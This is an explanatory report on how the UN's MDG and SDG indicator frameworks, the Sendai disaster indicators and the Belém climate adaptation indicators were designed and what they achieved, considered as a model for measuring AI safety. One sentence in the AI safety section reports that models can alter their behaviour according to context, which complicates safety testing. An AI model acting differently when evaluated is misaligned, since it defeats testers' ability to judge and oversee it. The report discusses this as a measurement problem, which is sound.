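# Designing global indicator frameworks for progress on AI safety

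## What is a global indicator framework?

A global indicator framework is an agreed list of statistics for judging whether countries are making progress towards shared aims. Each statistic comes with a definition, its data sources, a body responsible for it and a procedure for reviewing the results. The United Nations has run two large frameworks. The first tracked the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran to 2015 and dealt mostly with poverty, hunger, disease and schooling in developing countries. The second tracks the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which replaced the MDGs, apply to every country and run to 2030. Governments have not agreed on a comparable framework for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they could, and whether it would help, depends partly on how closely AI safety resembles the problems statisticians designed these frameworks to measure.

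### Goals, targets and indicators

A *goal* is a broad aim that states agree on, with no number attached. The first Millennium Development Goal (MDG) was to eradicate extreme poverty and hunger. A *target* is a specific result under a goal, ideally with a level and a date. The *Official list of MDGs* (2015), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), gives the first target under that goal as halving the proportion of people with an income below one dollar a day between 1990 and 2015. An *indicator* is a defined statistic for judging progress towards a target, in this case the share of the population below an international poverty line. The *baseline* is the indicator's value at the start, here the 1990 poverty rate, which is needed to judge whether poverty has halved.

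A target and its indicator can come to differ even in a case this simple. The target kept the politicians' wording, "one dollar a day", while statisticians raised the poverty line in the indicator to $1.25 as they revised their price comparisons.

Each SDG indicator also has a *custodian agency*, the international body that defines its method and compiles internationally comparable data. According to *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), by a task team of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), custodians also help countries build statistical capacity, check estimates with governments and write up the global results. The IAEG-SDGs, whose members are national statisticians, maintains the list of indicators. Some indicators were added before anyone had a working method for them, and the group sorts indicators into tiers by readiness.

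Evaluators also distinguish indicators by how close they are to the result people care about. The examples below come from the United Nations' official list, the *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals*.

| Measure | What it captures | SDG example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, staff and other resources | Aid for medical research and basic health (3.b.2); density of health workers (3.c.1) |
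| Process | Laws, plans and procedures | Number of countries with national disaster risk strategies (1.5.3); legal frameworks for equality between the sexes (5.1.1) |
| Output | Services that people receive | Share of births with skilled health personnel present (3.1.2) |
| Outcome | The result that matters | Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births (3.1.1) |

Progress on one indicator does not guarantee progress on a related one. Skilled personnel attended 87 per cent of births in 2025, up from 80 per cent in 2015 and close to the 90 per cent sought for 2030, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which compiles notes by the custodian agencies. Yet maternal mortality in 2023 was still nearly three times its target level. The agencies note that having a trained person present does not ensure good or timely care.

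A *preparedness indicator* measures the laws, institutions or capacities in place before harm occurs. For example, SDG indicator 3.d.1 measures countries' capacity to handle health emergencies. When a type of disaster is rare, a government may have little else to report in most years, which is one reason preparedness indicators look attractive for AI.

### From the MDGs to the SDGs

The MDGs grew out of the Millennium Declaration, which 189 countries signed in September 2000. Officials turned the declaration into 8 goals and 18 targets. Experts from the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on 48 indicators to go with them (UN Millennium Project, *Goals, targets and indicators*). Further commitments at a 2005 summit led to a revised framework of 21 targets and 60 indicators (United Nations, 2008). Most of the goals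 described results in developing countries. Rich countries appeared chiefly in the eighth, on aid, trade and debt.

Governments negotiated the successor themselves from 2012 to 2015, first in a working group of member states and then among the full membership. Charities, businesses and academics took part, and a public survey drew more than 7 million responses. In 2015 all 193 UN members adopted 17 goals and 169 targets, which added climate, inequality, cities, oceans and justice to the older concerns and applied to rich countries as much as to poor ones.

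The statisticians then had to write indicators for targets whose wording they could not change. The General Assembly adopted their list in July 2017, almost two years after the goals. Since the refinements of March 2026, the list has contained 234 different indicators. The UN Statistics Division's *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* shows 251 entries because 13 indicators appear under two or three targets each. The Statistical Commission, the UN body of chief statisticians, adjusts the list every year and has reviewed it in full twice, in 2020 and 2025. The 2020 review led to 36 major changes. Countries and regions can add their own indicators.

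The two frameworks also differ in who drafted them. A small group of officials drafted the MDGs, with little input from the governments that had to meet them. Every government helped draft the SDGs, which made the list longer. IAEG-SDGs concede that having 169 targets may have left too little attention for each one and made progress harder to explain.

### Maternal mortality from end to end

The third SDG is to "ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages", which no single statistic could capture. Target 3.1 is much narrower. It aims for fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births worldwide by 2030, but doesn't set a level for any one country. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore also uses national targets, which appear in its *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025). Each country should cut its maternal mortality ratio by at least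 two thirds from its 2010 baseline, and none should end above 140, twice the global figure. A country that started above 420 must therefore cut its ratio by more than two thirds. Countries already below 70 in 2010 should instead close the gaps between groups of women within the country.

WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the technical sheet for indicator 3.1.1, defines a maternal death as the death of a woman while pregnant or within 42 days of the end of pregnancy, from any cause that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. This includes a death from heart disease that pregnancy aggravated, but not a death in a car crash. WHO leaves out deaths after day 42, even from obstetric causes, to keep the figures comparable, because only 70 of the 147 countries and territories that send it death-registration data record these late deaths.

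WHO is the custodian. It shares the calculation with UNICEF, the UN Population Fund, the World Bank and the UN Population Division, which have worked together as an estimation group since 2006.

The raw data come from national statistical offices and health ministries. A country that registers every death with a certified cause can send counts each year, but many countries cannot. WHO found in 2020 that over two thirds of low-income countries had no standard system for reporting causes of death. Household surveys, typically run every five to seven years, fill part of the gap by asking people about sisters who have died and whether the death came during or soon after a pregnancy. The latest estimates drew on 5,727 country-years of data. In Europe and Northern America about three quarters of these came from civil registers, while in sub-Saharan Africa 86 per cent came from surveys.

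Registers also omit some deaths and list others under the wrong cause. WHO estimates that registers correctly identify 71.4 per cent of the maternal deaths they contain. If registrars never mislabelled other deaths as maternal, dividing the count by 0.714 would correct for the misclassified maternal deaths, raising the count by 40 per cent.

To deal with deaths that nobody registered, the agencies start from a proportion. They take the share of all deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that had maternal causes (PM), and apply it to UN estimates of all deaths in that group (D) and of live births (B):

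Maternal mortality ratio = PM × (D ÷ B) × 100,000

Suppose a country has 500,000 births and registers 5,000 deaths of women in this age group, 500 of them maternal, but the UN estimates that 10,000 such women died. Dividing the registered maternal deaths by births would give a ratio of 100 per 100,000 births. The agencies would instead apply the registered proportion of maternal deaths, 10 per cent, to the estimated 10,000 deaths, which gives 1,000 maternal deaths and a ratio of 200. The method works as long as registrars miss maternal deaths and other deaths at about the same rate.

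Where data are scarce, a statistical model predicts the maternal share of deaths from income per head, the fertility rate and the proportion of births attended by skilled personnel (output indicator 3.1.2). The prediction excludes deaths related to HIV, which the agencies estimate separately. The model also allows for differences between countries and regions. If a country has no maternal mortality data, its figure comes only from those three variables and its region. The outcome indicator for that country then depends partly on the output indicator, so a fall in maternal mortality is poor evidence that better attendance at births has saved lives.

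WHO gives an 80 per cent uncertainty interval for every estimate. The global ratio for 2023 was 197, with an interval from 174 to 234. Intervals for single countries can be far wider. The Central African Republic's estimate was 692, with an interval from 333 to 1,299. WHO also revises its estimates for past years. Its *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) put the global ratio for 2020 at 223, but after the 2025 round the figure for that year was 211, according to UNICEF's *Aid cuts threaten fragile progress in ending maternal deaths, UN agencies warn*. Such changes come from new data and a revised method, and WHO warns readers not to mistake them for trends.

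Governments see the figures before the public does. Between October and December 2024, WHO gave national officials the draft estimates for their countries, along with the sources and methods, and invited them to comment and to send data the agencies had missed, and some did. The agencies do not have to adopt a government's own number, so the published estimate may differ from the official national statistic.

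The results then go into the global SDG database, which grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million by 2025. The UN Secretary-General's annual progress report draws on inputs from more than 50 international and regional organisations. IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026) describes how the UN prepares the report for the High-level Political Forum, the yearly meeting at which governments review the goals. Governments can also present voluntary national reviews there, which are their own accounts of progress. In 2026, they had data showing that the global maternal mortality ratio had fallen from 328 in 2000 to 228 in 2015 and 197 in 2023, an average fall of 2.2 per cent a year. Reaching 70 by 2030 would require an average fall of 14.8 per cent a year.

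### Goals without legal force

No court or inspector enforces target 3.1. The SDGs rest on a General Assembly resolution, and a government that misses a target breaks no law and faces no penalty. The framework is meant to influence governments in other ways. Regular figures can draw attention to a problem that ministers would otherwise neglect. Because custodians calculate them in the same way everywhere, a donor, a newspaper or an opposition party can compare one country with its neighbours. A target with a date also gives a ministry something to plan and budget for. IAEG-SDGs similarly argue that indicators guide attention and help turn broad goals into action, as well as monitoring progress. Researchers disagree about whether the goals have actually changed how governments behave.

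### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety here means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. In an accident, a system fails or behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as through fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop a system. The concern is mainly with *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. A small number of companies, called *frontier developers*, train these models.

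This is narrower than the scope of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and over 100 other experts survey the field under a mandate from governments. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), their review also covers "systemic risks". These include effects on the labour market, which are outside the scope here.

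Maternal mortality is hard to measure, but in some ways it is easier to measure than AI safety. A death is a discrete event, and doctors around the world classify its cause using a common manual. An *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm, has no equivalent of the death certificate. Live births are the obvious denominator for maternal deaths, but AI incidents could be counted per user, per query or per deployed system, and each choice could give a different trend.

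The gravest outcomes are also hard to measure because they may never have happened. If AI systems were safe, a year would pass without a catastrophe, but the same would probably happen if they were dangerous and people were lucky. Testing the models directly only partly solves this problem. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that models can alter their behaviour according to context, which complicates safety testing. Developers also hold much of the relevant data, and national statistical offices have no routine access to it. WHO updates its maternal mortality estimates every two or three years, which is often enough for that subject, but several generations of AI models may come and go in that time.

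## How were the SDG indicators chosen, and could countries supply the data?

Governments settled the wording of the SDG targets before statisticians had worked out how to measure them. In March 2026 a task team of the IAEG-SDGs reported to the UN Statistical Commission on what followed. Many of the team's 26 members had helped to set up the framework, and the team calls it a major achievement on balance. The team also describes a rushed selection of indicators, targets that were hard to measure, and countries that still lack much of the data.

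### Targets first, indicators second

Statisticians had tried to influence the targets. By early 2014 they had sent the governments' working group 29 notes on what national and international statistics could cover. In June 2014 they matched possible indicators to the draft targets and checked whether data existed. UN statisticians also asked for targets with numbers and dates, set realistically given past trends. They thought politicians should choose the goals themselves. But the statisticians had no formal place in the negotiations, and they often had to answer requests at short notice.

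After the working group published its proposal, the remaining talks continued on the understanding that nobody would change the substance of the targets. The resolution that adopted the goals also called for preserving their political balance and ambition.

In December 2014 the diplomats leading the negotiations asked for a preliminary list of indicators by the following March. Experts from international agencies proposed 304, and statistical offices in 70 countries hurriedly rated them. The Statistical Commission then created the IAEG-SDGs and gave it until March 2016 to deliver a complete framework. The group first met in June 2015, about nine months before the deadline. It held three open consultations between August and December and received over 12,000 comments from more than 400 organisations. It originally planned to have one indicator per target, but had to drop this plan because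 many targets covered several things. The Commission accepted the first version as a practical starting point, and refining it took another year.

### Why most targets carry no number

Only about 30 per cent of the SDG targets state a level to reach, according to an estimate by Gennari and D'Orazio (2020) that the IAEG-SDGs task team cites. The maternal mortality target states one, but Target 16.5, to "substantially reduce corruption and bribery in all their forms", is more typical. Its two indicators track bribes involving members of the public and bribes involving businesses. They can show whether bribery fell, but nobody has defined how large a fall would be substantial, and they do not measure corruption that involves no bribe.

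The task team blames the separation of political negotiations from technical work. Statisticians had already asked for better-defined targets after the MDGs, but the negotiators were free to ignore the request. Diplomacy probably played a part too, because 193 governments can more easily accept a verb such as "reduce" than a figure that some of them expect to miss.

The missing numbers affect how people read the headline results. In 2026 the UN found that 36 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track, nearly half were stalling and 15 per cent were going backwards, according to Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026). Where a target has no number or no baseline, each organisation has to choose its own test of progress, and the UN, the EU's statistical office and independent researchers have used different ones.

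### Politics inside a technical group

International agencies had led the work on the MDG indicators. For the SDGs, the Statistical Commission made national statistical offices the members of the indicator group (the IAEG-SDGs) and gave the agencies observer status, so that countries would feel the framework was theirs. This also gave governments a way to intervene. Some governments told their representatives in the group to oppose indicators they considered politically sensitive, the IAEG-SDGs task team reports. Some agencies also lobbied national ministries to support indicators whose methods worried the group. The pressure eased as the people involved got to know one another.

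Charities, academics and businesses had less access at first. At the early meetings they could only read a prepared joint statement at the end of each session, so they could not present differing views. Their access improved later, and campaigners helped get deaths in conflict onto the list of indicators (indicator 16.1.2).

Political attention sometimes made measurement easier. Once corruption and illicit financial flows were on a UN list, statistical offices could justify collecting data on subjects that many had avoided. Inequality and subsidies have proved harder to measure. The task team notes that some governments may deliberately limit data on them to control the public narrative.

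### Three tiers of readiness

The group introduced its tiers in 2016, with the criteria below.

| Tier | Criteria | At adoption | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I | Clear concept and agreed international method; countries regularly produce data, covering at least half of the countries and half of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant | 83 | 165 |
| Tier II | Clear concept and agreed international method, but countries do not regularly produce data | 59 | 61 |
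| Tier III | No agreed international method yet, though work on one is under way or planned | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Parts of the indicator fall into different tiers | 5 | 8 |
| Total | | 230 | 234 |

More than a third of the indicators therefore had no agreed method when governments adopted them. Custodian agencies worked on the methods with countries and outside experts, then asked the group to move each indicator to a higher tier. The group considered almost 100 such requests between 2017 and 2019, and by 2020 Tier III was empty.

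That is quick for official statistics, where a new international standard normally takes years. Experts agreed on methods even for difficult subjects such as violence against children and deaths in conflict. The tiers probably helped by showing what work was unfinished and giving each custodian a reason to complete it. However, the custodian agencies complained that the group applied the criteria unevenly, and some indicators had no custodian.

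The group could change indicators that had proved unworkable, so an empty Tier III does not mean that it found a method for each of the original 83. Tier III is unlikely to fill up again, because in the 2025 review the group refused to consider any new indicator without an agreed method. That spares countries extra work, but a similar rule for AI safety would exclude many possible indicators.

The tier totals also make the data look more complete than they are. Tier II is about the same size as at the start, so countries still do not produce regular figures for a quarter of the indicators. Even a Tier I indicator may lack regular data from almost half the countries in a region.

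### What countries could supply

Assessing whether a country is improving requires figures for at least two dates. The IAEG-SDGs task team counts data as showing a trend if there are two or more figures since 2015. Even by this low standard, coverage is below 30 per cent for several goals, including Goal 5 on gender equality, Goal 11 on cities, Goal 13 on climate and Goal 16 on peace, justice and institutions. Coverage for Goal 5 rises to 57.4 per cent if a single figure from any year is enough. Much of the available data on gender equality must therefore be either one-off figures or out of date.

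Across all goals, almost 70 per cent of indicators have good coverage by the UN's measure, but Anderson (2023), whom the task team also cites, found that only about 55 per cent had sufficient data at country level. Still, the global database has grown from 115 indicators in 2016 to 232 in 2025.

Some countries lack the survey or register that an indicator needs. In others, laws impede data collection, or no ministry considers the subject a priority. Some indicators are also hard to measure because the group tried to cover the whole of a broad target and accepted indicators that have many components or need whole new survey modules. Countries often use rough substitutes instead. Under the framework, countries should also break down results by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and location where relevant. Figures by disability are especially scarce, and statisticians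 have no agreed international definition for some groups, such as undocumented migrants.

These gaps matter more because they are not random. Countries tend to produce figures that serve their own plans, and some avoid figures that would embarrass them, so the available data may make conditions look better than they are. False figures may be harder to notice than missing ones. The task team argues that incomplete coverage is not in itself a failure and that fewer, better indicators may be worth more than a full table, but that there must be safeguards against countries leaving out the subjects on which they do badly.

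### The missing money

The task team cites two early estimates of what monitoring would cost. In 2015, Espey and colleagues estimated $1 billion a year. In 2016, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data estimated $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year until 2023 for 144 low- and middle-income countries, or about $20 million per country per year. The second estimate covered only Tier I and Tier II indicators, so it excluded the one-third of indicators that still needed a method.

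These figures may not have affected which indicators the group chose. Governments and agencies expected new funding to follow the adoption of the goals, but most of it never arrived. Since then, many statistical offices have had to measure more with flat or falling budgets. The custodians are supposed to help countries collect data but often have no money set aside for it. Small island states are worst placed, because a handful of staff must produce the same statistics as a large country's office.

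### Whose figure counts?

Custodian agencies adjust national data that use a different definition and fill gaps with models, as WHO does for maternal deaths. Many national statistical offices complained that they could not see how an agency had arrived at its figure for their country. The IAEG-SDGs pressed agencies to disclose their models and to let countries check estimates before release. For a time, no procedure existed for settling disagreements, and some disputes blocked publication.

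The group and the agencies have since agreed on guidelines that let countries review the figures, but agencies follow them unevenly. Countries do not always answer requests, which may be unclear, go to an outdated address or reach an office with no specialist in the subject.

Better procedure will not remove the conflict between making figures comparable and getting governments to accept them. A donor cannot compare two countries that define a maternal death differently unless an agency adjusts their figures. But a government can then dismiss a poor result as a foreign agency's guess, and that objection has some merit where the country has supplied no data. Giving governments a veto would be worse, since those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to use it.

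### The Sendai disaster indicators

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which runs from 2015 to 2030, covers a single subject. It has seven targets and 38 indicators, which a working group of government experts recommended. *Indicators and their linkages to the SDGs*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists all the indicators. Twenty-two measure losses, such as deaths, people whose homes were destroyed and damage to hospitals. The other 16 cover disaster strategies, international support and early warning.

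Most of the Sendai targets are as vague about levels as the SDG targets. One, for instance, is to "substantially reduce" disaster deaths. But it also specifies that the average death rate in 2020–2030 should be compared with the average in 2005–2015. This fixes the baseline and the direction, and averaging over about ten years reduces the effect of one very bad year. Any framework for rare disasters would need something similar.

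Countries can also use the data they report under Sendai for the SDGs. The number of people killed, missing or directly affected by disasters per 100,000 population is an indicator under the SDGs on poverty, cities and climate, and all three use the Sendai figures. In each country, a national coordinator checks other contributors' entries before they become part of the country's submission. Figures for infrastructure damage are less comparable because each government decides which facilities count as critical.

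### The Belém adaptation indicators

Climate negotiators have had a harder time choosing indicators. The 2015 Paris Agreement includes a Global Goal on Adaptation, which is to make countries more resilient and less vulnerable to climate change. It had no targets until 2023, when governments agreed on 11. *From aspiration to application* (2026), a briefing from the development research institute IIED, describes the search for indicators. In September 2024 the officials chairing the UN climate talks appointed 78 experts, who had to work through roughly 10,000 candidates. Governments didn't settle on a maximum of 100 until late that year, and they issued more than 50 lines of guidance while the work was under way. The experts delivered 100 indicators in September 2025.

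Two months later, at the COP30 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, governments adopted 59 indicators. Switzerland complained that the Brazilian presidency had modified the indicators instead of selecting from the experts' list. A South American group, Grupo Sur, went further and called it a new list that governments had no part in drafting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records both objections. IDDRI, a French policy institute, also found that the adopted list differed significantly from the experts' wording and omitted some topics, including cross-border risks.

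The revised list appeared on 21 November, and the president declared it adopted the next day. Panama, Uruguay, Argentina, Paraguay and Ecuador objected, as did the EU, Switzerland, Canada, Sierra Leone and AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries. According to Third World Network, a campaigning research group, the decision stood because they spoke after it was adopted. Panama said it had tried to speak earlier but the chair had ignored it. The African Group, the least developed countries and a bloc of Brazil, South Africa, India and China supported the way forward.

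Some objections were about measurement. Sierra Leone called the indicators unclear, unmeasurable and in many cases unusable, and Canada expected them to make reporting more complex and less comprehensive. Others were about money. Panama could not accept a paragraph stating that the indicators created no new financial obligations. According to IISD's *COP 30 Outcome*, the technical work had become closely tied to the negotiations over adaptation finance. Poorer countries had reason to worry that donors would use the results to decide who deserved help.

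The text that governments adopted protects them against this, but it has considerable drawbacks. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), the official record, describes the indicators as voluntary and non-punitive. Donors may not make them a condition of climate funding, and the indicators are not meant for comparing countries. They also set no standard global method. For example, one indicator is the proportion of people using sanitation that is "safely managed and climate-resilient", but two governments could define climate-resilient quite differently. Several countries had wanted this flexibility from the start. Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that the Arab Group opposed a single methodology, while Japan wanted to rely on the experts.

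IIED judges the outcome less harshly. Its analysts argue that a perfect list was never realistic because governments had not decided whether the indicators were for adding up global progress, national reporting, learning or discussions about support, and each purpose calls for a different design. They suggest countries start by testing a small subset. Yes-or-no and numerical indicators may be easiest to start with, according to OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026), though developing countries will need help.

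Work on the methods has barely begun. In November 2026 the next conference, COP31, approved a technical task force to improve the indicators using the results of voluntary tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. UNFCCC's *Draft text on CMA agenda item 9(a)* (2026), dated three days before the conference closed, proposed that the task force finish in November 2027. Governments plan to review the indicators in 2029, after the second global stocktake of progress under the Paris Agreement. The SDG framework also began with many indicators that had no method, but it labelled each of them and had agencies to develop the methods.

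### A smaller list, and statisticians in the room

The IAEG-SDGs task team wants any successor to the SDGs to have a small core of indicators that every country reports. Regions, countries and specialist bodies could add their own. The global biodiversity framework already works roughly like this, with headline indicators and a second layer of component indicators, although many countries still lack the staff and money to report. The team also wants statisticians to have a formal advisory role while politicians are still writing the targets, so that governments know whether an indicator is feasible, and what it will cost, before they adopt it.

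Statisticians make a good case for giving statisticians a larger role, though they have an interest in recommending it. Most of the trouble with unmeasurable targets arose because the order of work meant that nobody could correct a target after discovering that it couldn't be measured.

At Belém, the experts finished their list before governments adopted any indicators, but the presidency rewrote it in the last days, so the advice may not be enough. An advisory role is worth little if the final text can change without another technical check. A short list can also be harder to use than a long one. The Belém list has about a quarter as many indicators as the SDGs, yet countries still do not know exactly what most of them measure. Cutting indicators is also risky because governments may most want to remove the ones that would expose their shortcomings.

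## Did the MDGs and SDGs change what governments did?

Even a framework with clear indicators and good data achieves little if governments ignore it. In September 2015, shortly before the MDGs expired, a *Financial Times* editorial dismissed them as a "bureaucratic accounting exercise with scant impact on reality". *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) quotes this judgement but also shows that child survival in the poorest countries improved much faster after 2000 than before. The editorial could still be right, because progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to a UN goal.

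### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Every UN member signed up to the MDGs, so researchers cannot compare countries that adopted them with countries that did not. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, also points out that the goals covered the years from 1990 to 2015, but governments adopted the Millennium Declaration only in September 2000, 40 per cent of the way through. Progress made in the 1990s therefore counted towards the goals even though it could not have been a response to them.

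Many campaigns also predated the declaration. World leaders set ten-year goals for children's health, nutrition and education at a summit in 1990, the UN's AIDS programme (UNAIDS) started work in 1996, and WHO and its partners launched a malaria campaign in 1998. The MDGs adopted many of these aims. African economies also grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, the fastest growth for any seven-year period in the continent's history, according to Easterly (2009) in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*. Growth that fast would have reduced poverty and helped to pay for clinics even without a UN target.

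Reaching a target is weak evidence of an effect for another reason. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) reports that Jan Vandemoortele, one of the designers of the MDGs, has said the drafters set the levels and dates by extending global trends. The world could meet such a target by carrying on as before.

### Meeting a target and speeding up

A better test is whether progress accelerated after governments adopted the goals. One MDG target was to cut child mortality by two thirds between 1990 and 2015, which required an average fall of about 4.3 per cent a year. Suppose child mortality in country A falls by 4.5 per cent a year throughout the period. In country B it falls by 1 per cent a year until 2000 and by 4 per cent a year afterwards.

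| Deaths per 1,000 births | 1990 | 2000 | 2015 | Target for 2015 | 2015 if the 1990s trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 57 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| Country B | 200 | 181 | 98 | 67 | 156 |

Country A meets the target without changing its rate of progress, so the target may have had no effect there. Country B misses the target by a wide margin, yet by 2015 it has 58 fewer deaths per 1,000 births than it would have had if its old trend had continued.

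McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that 99 million fewer people had access to clean water in 2015 than if the trends of the 1990s had continued, even though clean water is often counted among the MDGs' successes.

Acceleration suggests that the goals had an effect but doesn't prove it. Country B might have sped up because a civil war ended there in 2001. Steady progress doesn't rule out an effect either, since the goals might have prevented a slowdown in country A.

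### Did progress speed up?

McArthur and Rasmussen compared rates of progress before and after 2000 in up to 154 developing countries. They counted the countries that sped up, tested whether the change in the average rate was larger than chance would explain, and estimated how many extra people survived. Where the data allowed, they used two baselines, one covering the 1990s and the other 1996 to 2001. The second left out the unusually slow years after the Cold War and accounted for how little people talked about the MDGs before 2002.

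| Average annual fall | 1990–2000 | 1996–2001 | 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality, low-income countries | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Child mortality, middle-income countries | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Maternal mortality, low-income countries | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Maternal mortality, middle-income countries | 3.2% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

Low-income countries clearly sped up their progress on child mortality, whichever baseline is used. The evidence is weaker for maternal mortality, where the improvement on the 1996–2001 rate is only marginally significant. Middle-income countries did not speed up on either measure. Results in other areas were mixed. The rate of progress on sanitation barely changed, and only 37 of 150 countries did better than before on forest cover.

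McArthur and Rasmussen updated their estimates for a journal article in 2018. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* gives the new total as 20.9 million to 30.3 million lives saved by faster progress, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Children account for 9.7 million to 18.7 million of these, AIDS for 7.7 million, tuberculosis for about 3.2 million and maternal deaths for 400,000 to 657,000. McArthur and Rasmussen say their estimates do not test what caused the improvement. McArthur also discloses that he managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the Secretary-General on how to achieve the goals.

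Friedman looked for the year in which the trend changed for each of the 19 MDG indicators that had enough annual data for 1990 to 2010. He fitted a trend line with a single break to each indicator, trying every year from 1992 to 2008 and keeping the one that fitted best. He reasoned that if progress had sped up by 2000, the Millennium Declaration could not have been the cause. He ran the test on all developing countries and on the poorest alone, each time with and without the countries that most influenced the result.

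Across all developing countries, ten of the 19 indicators showed no significant change in their rate of progress. Progress had sped up by 2000 on six indicators and slowed down on two. It sped up later only on debt service, the share of export income that countries spend on repaying debts. Debt service was also the only indicator on which progress sped up after 2000 in all four versions of the test. The decline in child mortality had sped up by 2000 in all four. Friedman also tested nine indicators outside the MDGs, such as food production and military spending, and most showed no change. He concedes that he chose them partly because the data were available.

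### Why the two studies disagree

Friedman disagrees with McArthur and Rasmussen partly because they measured different things. For AIDS, Friedman used the share of adults living with HIV, and found that its rise began to slow in 1997. McArthur and Rasmussen used deaths and access to treatment. Treatment keeps infected people alive, so deaths can fall sharply while the share with HIV stays high. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poor countries, made its first grants in 2003, and AIDS deaths in Africa halved between 2005 and 2015. Friedman's measure largely doesn't reflect that fall. He also lacked the data to test maternal mortality, hunger or primary school completion.

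They also treat the late 1990s differently. If the fall in child mortality sped up in 1997 and again in 2003, a model that allows only one break might identify only the one in 1997. Comparing averages has the opposite weakness, since it can attribute to the years after 2000 an acceleration that had already begun. The table above suggests that this matters, because child mortality in low-income countries was already falling faster in 1996–2001 than over the 1990s as a whole.

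The estimates of lives saved depend heavily on what is assumed to have happened without the goals. Using the later baseline instead of the 1990s one cuts the estimated number of children saved almost by half. Both baselines assume that progress would have continued at its old average rate, but it might have kept accelerating anyway. The data are also unstable. The UN first estimated the 2009 child mortality rate in developing countries at 66 deaths per 1,000 births, but revised estimates published in 2015 put it at 58.

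These results can be reconciled. Friedman gives good reason to doubt that the declaration started the acceleration in child survival, but he accepts that the MDGs may have sustained it, or started one in some countries, such as those in sub-Saharan Africa. McArthur and Rasmussen show that the poorest countries did much better after 2000, but not why. An acceleration that began before 2000 could also partly reflect earlier global goals, such as those of the 1990 children's summit.

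Another approach is to look for the steps by which the goals would have worked. *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, reasons that governments responding to the MDGs would have spent more on health and extended immunisation, clean water and sanitation. It finds that child mortality fell faster after 2000, but concludes that the MDGs did not change the trend across 129 developing countries as a group.

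Economic growth does not fully explain the pattern either. McArthur and Rasmussen argue that anyone who credits growth must explain why the same growth brought such different results for AIDS, schooling and water.

### Where the money and attention went

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues coordinated 11 case studies, each on the worldwide effects of one MDG or target. They also compiled figures on aid from rich countries. The table gives average annual aid commitments in 2011 dollars and each sector's share of the aid that donors assigned to particular sectors.

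| Sector | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | $0.4 billion (1%) | $2.1 billion (4%) | $5.7 billion (7%) |
| Education | $3.6 billion (10%) | $7.4 billion (14%) | $9.6 billion (12%) |
| Water and sanitation | $3.6 billion (10%) | $3.8 billion (7%) | $5.9 billion (7%) |
| Agriculture | $2.8 billion (7%) | $2.8 billion (5%) | $4.6 billion (5%) |

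An MDG target was not enough to attract money. Aid for HIV grew fourteenfold, but the shares of aid going to water and agriculture fell, even though the MDGs also had targets for water, sanitation and hunger. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call the targets on hunger and employment "poor cousins" that attracted little interest. Both were under the same goal as income poverty, which overshadowed them. Hunger became a political priority only after food prices rose in 2008.

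Even for HIV, the goal may have been more a result of political pressure than a source of it. Nattrass, who wrote that case study, argues that the AIDS movement shaped the MDGs. Activists were already winning funds before 2000. Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, made sure HIV was on the list and then used the goal to lobby for more money. The movement later secured an additional target on access to treatment. The goal probably helped people who were already organised rather than creating a new priority.

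The case studies also found that measured aims crowded out unmeasured ones. Governments had agreed in 1990 to improve early childhood education, adult literacy and the quality of schooling, but the MDG target covered only primary education. The gender equality goal sidelined most of the plan from the 1995 Beijing conference on women. The maternal mortality target drew attention away from wider sexual and reproductive health. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues describe a "knowledge effect", in which an indicator gradually changes what people mean by the thing it measures. Equal numbers of girls and boys in school, for example, came to stand for equality between women and men.

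Some indicators were poor choices even for their own targets. Measles vaccination was one of three indicators for child mortality, although measles caused only about 4 per cent of child deaths by later estimates. One case study suggests that officials chose it because vaccinating against measles is relatively easy. For maternal mortality, money went into increasingly elaborate models, while the health records that countries needed for planning were often neglected.

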